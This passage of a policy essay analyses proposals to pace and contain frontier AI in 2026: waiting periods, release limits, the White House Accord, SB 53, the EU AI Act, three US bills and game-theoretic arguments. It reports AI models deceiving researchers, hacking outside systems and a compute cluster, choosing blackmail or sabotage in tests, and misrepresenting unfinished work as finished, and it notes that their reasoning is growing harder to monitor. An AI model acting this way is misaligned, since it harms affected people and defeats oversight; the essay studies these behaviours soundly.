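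*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

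METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Enforcing a waiting period would require closer access than METR had for this review, because evaluators would need records of which model worked on which project.

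### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main finding is the best available evidence for urgency. It concerns "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of such tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

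Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

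Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

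In September, before METR reported, Lambert (2026) argued in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any fear about AI. He recalls that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. METR's data partly counters his argument, since test scores do not depend on company culture. But progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work, and an acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be an emergency. There is fairly strong evidence that progress has sped up, but it is much less certain that it will keep speeding up.

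### How much time a waiting period would gain

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, both far short of an extra year or two.

The delay is short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay is still longer than a single wait, because each generation arrives a little later and then has its own waiting period.

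A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that AI improves at a rate proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use, and that this ability doubles every 120 days if there is no wait. If every improvement has to wait w days, ability eventually grows at a lower daily rate, s, where

s × e^(s × w) = g

and g is the daily growth rate without a wait, about 0.0058.

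| Waiting period | Time for ability to double | Extra time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None |
| 14 days | 129 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 157 days | 110 days |
| 90 days | 172 days | 157 days |
| 270 days | 252 days | 396 days |

This is much cruder than Gould and Bostock's model, but it gives delays of a similar size. It also suggests that gaining a year would require waiting roughly nine months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research.

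Lifland gives separate estimates for two milestones on the way to superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. They agree well with Gould and Bostock's results, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

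### What would change the estimate

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The delay would be shorter if companies could use lesser upgrades immediately, or if the rule bound only one company and a competitor overtook it.

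The forecast depends even more on how quickly AI learns to judge research. A model can practise improving a test score because it gets quick feedback. Judging whether a better score reflects real value is harder to practise, since the answer may emerge only after people use the system. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to treat these as separate skills. If judgement improves as fast as the ability to raise scores, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If judgement improves one-sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is almost five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

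Both versions assume that compute grows at a fixed rate, about 180% a year. A cap on research compute would change that assumption directly, limiting both the experiments and the AI agents that help run them. A waiting period, by contrast, leaves researchers free to use all their chips with a slightly older model.

The waiting period has benefits beyond the days of delay. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and says that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. If the wait was long enough, testers might find a serious flaw before the model passed it on to the next one. Lifland also thinks companies would gain useful practice at pacing.

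### Criticism of Amodei's plan

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the plan does far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After Amodei's first essay, he likened the proposal to slowing to about 50. Häggström (2026) revises this to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and says the driver should stop. Even if six more generations of Claude remained before people lost control, and no progress took place during the waits, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half that.

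Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. A company that stopped alone would also leave the most advanced AI development to its competitors. Häggström is not persuaded, because he believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against.

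The danger from competitors is a good reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone, but it does not show that 14 days is enough, or that 60 would be. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. He would let development resume, as slowly as possible, only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

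Mowshowitz objects to the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract staff and customers and competitors then copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", so in his view the world gets a faster race and safety measures that will not work on superintelligence.

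In Amodei's defence, the proposed law sets a minimum that regulators could raise as they learned more. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and he agrees that states should be free to go further than federal law. The remaining dispute is whether careful engineering will still be enough when models are far more capable than people. Experience with today's models cannot settle that, so Amodei's defence depends on regulators' ability to raise the standard in time.

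Karpf, who writes about technology companies, accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not think that AI companies should set their own pace. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic can stay independent, because the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator on a much lower salary will eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside banks. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

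Karpf was writing about the first essay. The second meets part of his objection, because its proposals would make evaluators compulsory and let public agencies lengthen the waiting period and block dangerous models. METR's refusal of payment also helps, although it does nothing to reduce the temptation of a better-paid job. The proposals are not yet law, so for now Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, how long they wait and whether the experiment continues.

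## Limits on release and access

Once a model exists, its developer can still keep it private, offer it only to trusted users, restrict what it can access, guard its weights or withdraw it after release. Most existing laws on frontier AI, and most bills on it before the US Congress, concern this stage. These limits can protect the public from a dangerous product. They offer much less protection from a model its developer is already using internally, and almost none from weights that other people have downloaded.

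### Withholding a model: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the new model was expected to be a big improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set.

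On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Ortutay describes the decision as a delay. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision kept customers from connecting a deceptive agent to their email, files and servers. It also shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety, although the loss was modest if a successor was only weeks away. OpenAI set the standard for release, ran the tests and judged the result, and a competitor with a similar model could have judged differently.

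Keeping a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on releasing that model would have prevented very little. OpenAI addressed the danger with internal measures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

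### Release to selected users: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair those in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Amodei writes that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance.

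In a release like this, the developer checks who each user is, sets terms of use, keeps logs and can cut off anyone who breaks the terms. These measures make misuse harder to carry out and easier to trace. Restricted release works best against dangers that defenders can remove during the head start it gives them. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a few weeks of restricted access would do little to prepare a country for a new pathogen.

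The head start lasts only until someone else offers a similar model, perhaps with open weights. Every approved organisation adds employees and accounts that an attacker could exploit. The developer also has to choose whom to protect first. A small hospital may need the tool as much as a large bank, but it is less likely to be approved.

The developer's own staff keep their access during a staged release, as they do when a model is withheld. The most capable version can therefore remain with the people who are using it to build the next one.

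### Restricting what a released model can reach

A developer can sell a model widely but limit what it can do for each customer. For example, the developer can give the model no access to a command line, require a person to approve payments, or let the model help only verified security researchers with attack code. These limits make an error or a malicious request less likely to cause damage.

People buy agents to get things done, and these restrictions get in the way. Customers connect agents to their own accounts and may approve requests without reading them. Users of an open-weight model supply the tools themselves and can remove any restrictions that came with the model.

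Staff inside the developer often use versions with fewer restrictions, which a rule that covers only the public version would miss.

### Guarding the weights

All of these limits fail if someone steals the weights.

A company can protect weights by giving few people access, requiring two people to approve any transfer and limiting how fast data can leave its data centres. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the connection out of the building carried 10 megabits a second, copying the model would take about nine days, which would give the security team time to notice.

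Good security doesn't prevent misuse by people with legitimate access. Paying customers can also use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. In the July attack, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, so companies have to protect weights from their own models as well as from thieves and spies. Security no longer helps once a developer chooses to publish the weights.

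### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for all customers or move them back to an older version. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

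Withdrawing a model from the market prevents new use by customers, but it does not repair damage that agents have already done or stop copies that have been downloaded or have escaped. The developer's researchers can also keep using the model after it is withdrawn, so an effective withdrawal order would have to cover internal use explicitly.

### The June 2026 order

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a preliminary review by federal agencies. Developers can submit a new model for this review, which lasts 30 days, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

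These reviews may reveal a danger that the company missed, and a government warning would be hard to ignore. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part.

The government's practical influence may be greater than this suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. However, this influence depends on who is president, and it gives the public no rule that a court could enforce.

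### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

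1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, hears from both sets of auditors and makes sure that problems are fixed.

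The accord covers training as well as release, so it is broader than many rules for finished products. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who found a serious problem could report it to the board but could not stop a release.

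The signatories and their allies disagree about whether the accord is enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the accord's internal checks will help only when executives act on the warnings they receive.

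### California's SB 53

California has a binding law, SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased weights
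- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Every developer that the law covers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

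SB 53 makes a company disclose its safety rules and lets the state penalise it for breaking them. It does not require the state to approve a release or set a safety standard that every model must meet, so a company could comply and still release a model that outside experts considered dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds the same emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports in the laws of New York and Illinois.

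### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including with simulated attacks. Providers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

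These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

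This is the clearest formal power that any of these governments has over the release of frontier models. Providers still don't need a licence from the Commission to launch a model. The power also covers only the European market, so a company could keep a model out of Europe while selling it elsewhere or using it in an American laboratory.

Companies can adapt to these laws and keep their own definitions of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework can therefore cover dangerous models below those thresholds, but OpenAI can also rewrite it.

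### Three bills in Congress

Three US bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues, who compared the bills in early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No, and no binding federal safety standards | Yes, through a licence | No licence, but models must meet government standards |
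| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |

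The MONITOR Act has the simplest release rule, since a developer would have to wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act against a dangerous model, but without binding standards, a company might not know in advance what counts as dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act addresses internal use the most, because its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

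The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its slow timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR has found that the length of software task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued, the length would grow more than twentyfold before those measures took effect.

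None of the three is close to becoming law:

- Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.
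- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and asked experts for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

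Even so, the debate has moved far enough that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. In June, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also limit state law, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen then urged the Senate to set binding standards and let states go further.

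### The case against licensing

A licensing requirement would give the government a clear way to stop a dangerous release. It could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than start-ups can, and because regulators may depend on them for expertise. Large companies may also use that dependence to weaken the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic put the company's business interests first and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law.

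Supporters of licensing can answer part of this objection by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does with its compute and revenue thresholds. They can also point out that large companies have even more control without licensing, because they decide for themselves what to release. This is a good argument for outside authority, but it does not show that the authority would stay independent. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would at least not depend on developers for fees.

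A more practical worry is that review would be slow. Amodei, who supports a power to block releases, acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. Even a one-year delay would make most frontier models obsolete. If the licence covered only public release, the developer could use the model internally during a slow review, which would widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can examine.

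Reviewers also lack good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, objects that evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without these methods, a licensing office could approve models on weak evidence or hold back useful ones without good reason.

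A short deadline, such as the 30 days in Trump's order, would limit the delay. Amodei would also let regulators block a release only for the four dangers that his proposed tests cover, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could then focus on these few serious dangers and reverse an approval if new evidence appeared. These limits make fast review more plausible, but they cannot replace missing tests. Regulators would still have to decide whether to delay or allow the release of a model with uncertain results.

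A government that can block a model could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one it favours. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so Anthropic has reason to worry. Amodei wants the law to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published standards and a right of appeal to the courts would help, although an appeal could take longer than a model's useful life.

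The hardest objection to answer is that licensing would restrict open research. Independent researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works and to test safeguards, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack when commercial models refused to help. A high threshold would not affect most academic work, but a licensing office that took irreversible harm seriously would probably refuse to let anyone publish the weights of the most capable models. Giving researchers supervised access to those models on the developer's servers would preserve some of this research, but it would let the developer or the government decide who could do it.

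## The argument for containment, premise by premise

Every limit described so far would delay something useful or give someone new powers. The case for accepting those costs rests on four premises:

1. Danger: AI beyond some level of capability could cause a catastrophe.
2. Readiness: without limits, safety methods will not be ready before AI reaches that level.
3. Compliance: governments can make the limits hold, even against rivals.
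4. Cost: the limits cost less than the harm they prevent.

The scenarios and incidents of 2026 make the danger premise plausible, although nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. The other three premises are more contested.

### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its good behaviour has to generalise, or carry over, from training to cases nobody anticipated.

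*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation cut the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

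Training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked even better. These conversations were not much like the test, but they had the same effect as test-like examples with 28 times as much text. The model trained on them also did better in a wider audit of behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, hardly ever chose blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

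OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a small reasoning model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, and another copy on documents about badly behaved ones. The copies gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the difference disappeared when they worked as agents.

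The content of the documents may explain the conflict. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own principles, while OpenAI's contained stories about AI in general. OpenAI also left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they were trained on first.

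These methods did well in experiments but did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Anthropic credits them with improving its models since Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the versions that customers use are probably safer.

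Mistakes are also becoming harder to spot. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers will increasingly need to inspect a model's internal activity, but the methods for doing so are still immature.

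Safety researchers disagree even about today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considered most of them "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that persuade reviewers that unfinished work is finished, sometimes even when the reviewers are looking for that exact kind of cheating.

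Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), guesses in *Returning to ARC* that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is one expert's judgement. The evidence shows a serious chance, but not a certainty, that safety methods will not be ready, and the argument for moderate limits requires only a serious chance.

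### What extra time would be used for

More time could let developers apply existing methods more carefully or let researchers invent new ones. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but companies will apply them too poorly to prevent an AI takeover. In that case, a few more months of testing and repair could be very valuable.

If existing methods break down, the world will need a new approach, and a few months may not be enough to find one. Christiano expects efforts to delay uncontrollable AI to gain months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also expects that time to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up much of people's attention, so he wants researchers to start on new approaches now.

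A commenter on his post doubts that there are many alignment methods to apply more carefully. The commenter thinks that most alignment work is ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the recent hacking incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, regardless of how much each company had invested in alignment. If so, extra time won't help unless companies change how they use it.

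AI may be able to do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could use public tests to check whether a fix had worked. There may be no such tests for the problems that matter most for superintelligence, and the misleading reports that Redwood describes would then be hard to catch.

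The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to progress fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then brings diminishing returns. Christiano is less hopeful that watching methods fail will suggest how to fix them. He sees little conceptual difference between a model that hacks Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. Society should save most of its delay for the end if Bostrom is right, but an early delay could be just as useful if Christiano is.

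### The incentive to cheat

Even if time is valuable, nobody wants to be the only one to slow down. Suppose that countries A and B have agreed on a limit, and that each can keep to it or secretly break it. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with A's first:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

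If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore gains by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Bostrom lists among the ways an international pause could go wrong.

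Inspections can make an agreement worth keeping even if they don't catch every cheat, because they lower the average payoff from cheating. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a lone cheat early, and a cheat who is caught gets 0. The average payoff from cheating on a partner who complies is then 4 × (1 − d), which is less than the payoff of 3 from complying once d exceeds 25%.

But if B is cheating, A still does better by cheating too. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries comply and one in which both cheat, and which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to comply. Suppose that inspectors catch half of lone cheats and that A thinks B will comply with probability q. A's average payoff is 3q if it keeps the limit and 2q + (1 − q) if it breaks it, so keeping the limit is better only if q is above 50%.

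Fear of AI can have a similar effect. If leaders believe that any breach brings a 20% chance of losing control, and that both countries would then lose 10 points, the expected value of breaking the limit alone falls from 4 points to 2. Leaders who share this belief have a good reason to honour an agreement. But because an accident in either country would hurt both, the belief gives neither a reason to stop alone unless a second racer would add to the danger. Häggström's case for stopping unilaterally therefore depends on whether each additional racer makes a catastrophe more likely or sooner.

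The real situation is harder than this game. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a cheat in the next round, but a decisive lead in AI might mean there is no next round. Several companies and governments are also involved, and each has to trust all the others.

### What past limits on technology achieved

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit the spread, as did the difficulty of making the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. The treaty also did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, and the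 world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for restricting who has a technology than for limiting how far its leading developers advance it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It could hide this work because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. Harmless and dangerous AI research are just as hard to tell apart, although a large data centre is easier to find than a laboratory.

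The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was much more successful. Every country has ratified it, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members comply. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. AI also has few chip suppliers, and trade restrictions could work similarly. But air samples can't reveal a secret training run, and weaker AI is only a partial substitute for the most advanced systems.

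In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. They called these precautions "containment". The US government made similar rules a condition of research funding in 1976, then relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared. This example is encouraging for people who want to pace AI, but recombinant DNA research was a small, mostly academic field, public funders could enforce the rules, and little money was at stake.

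Human cloning shows how much easier restraint is when few people want the technology. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human anywhere. The procedure often fails in animals and offers no military advantage and little profit. Even so, strong norms don't stop everyone. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison.

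Encryption is the closest precedent for limits on software, and those limits failed. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes how the US government restricted exports of encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Protesters printed the code for one algorithm on a T-shirt. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

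Restraint has lasted where cheating was easy to detect or brought little benefit. Frontier AI could bring enormous benefits, and its development is only partly visible. The record therefore gives some support to limits on the chip supply and to short pauses, but little to a ceiling that every country must respect for decades.

### The argument about China

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would use it to catch up. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump and makes this argument against Amodei's proposals. The objection is serious because the American lead is short, and a country that falls behind in AI may also fall behind in cyber defence and weapons.

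Anthropic shares the fear but thinks that chip controls can allow time for safety work. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* estimates that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that this would also help safety talks with Chinese experts.

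The leading country can use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would use up about four months of that lead. A lead of a year or more could comfortably cover this, but a lead of a few months might not. But building a longer lead may convince China that the United States wants dominance rather than safety, and so make an agreement less likely.

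Other writers question whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one kind of model would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, there is little reason to assume the country that built it will still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises the belief that whoever first develops human-level AI wins everything.

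A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. The newsletter essay *America First* speculates that foreign developers depend so heavily on the published capabilities of American models that coordination among American companies could be enough to slow the frontier. The essay acknowledges that nobody has measured this dependence well. Bostrom thinks that even if the two countries were level in AI, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

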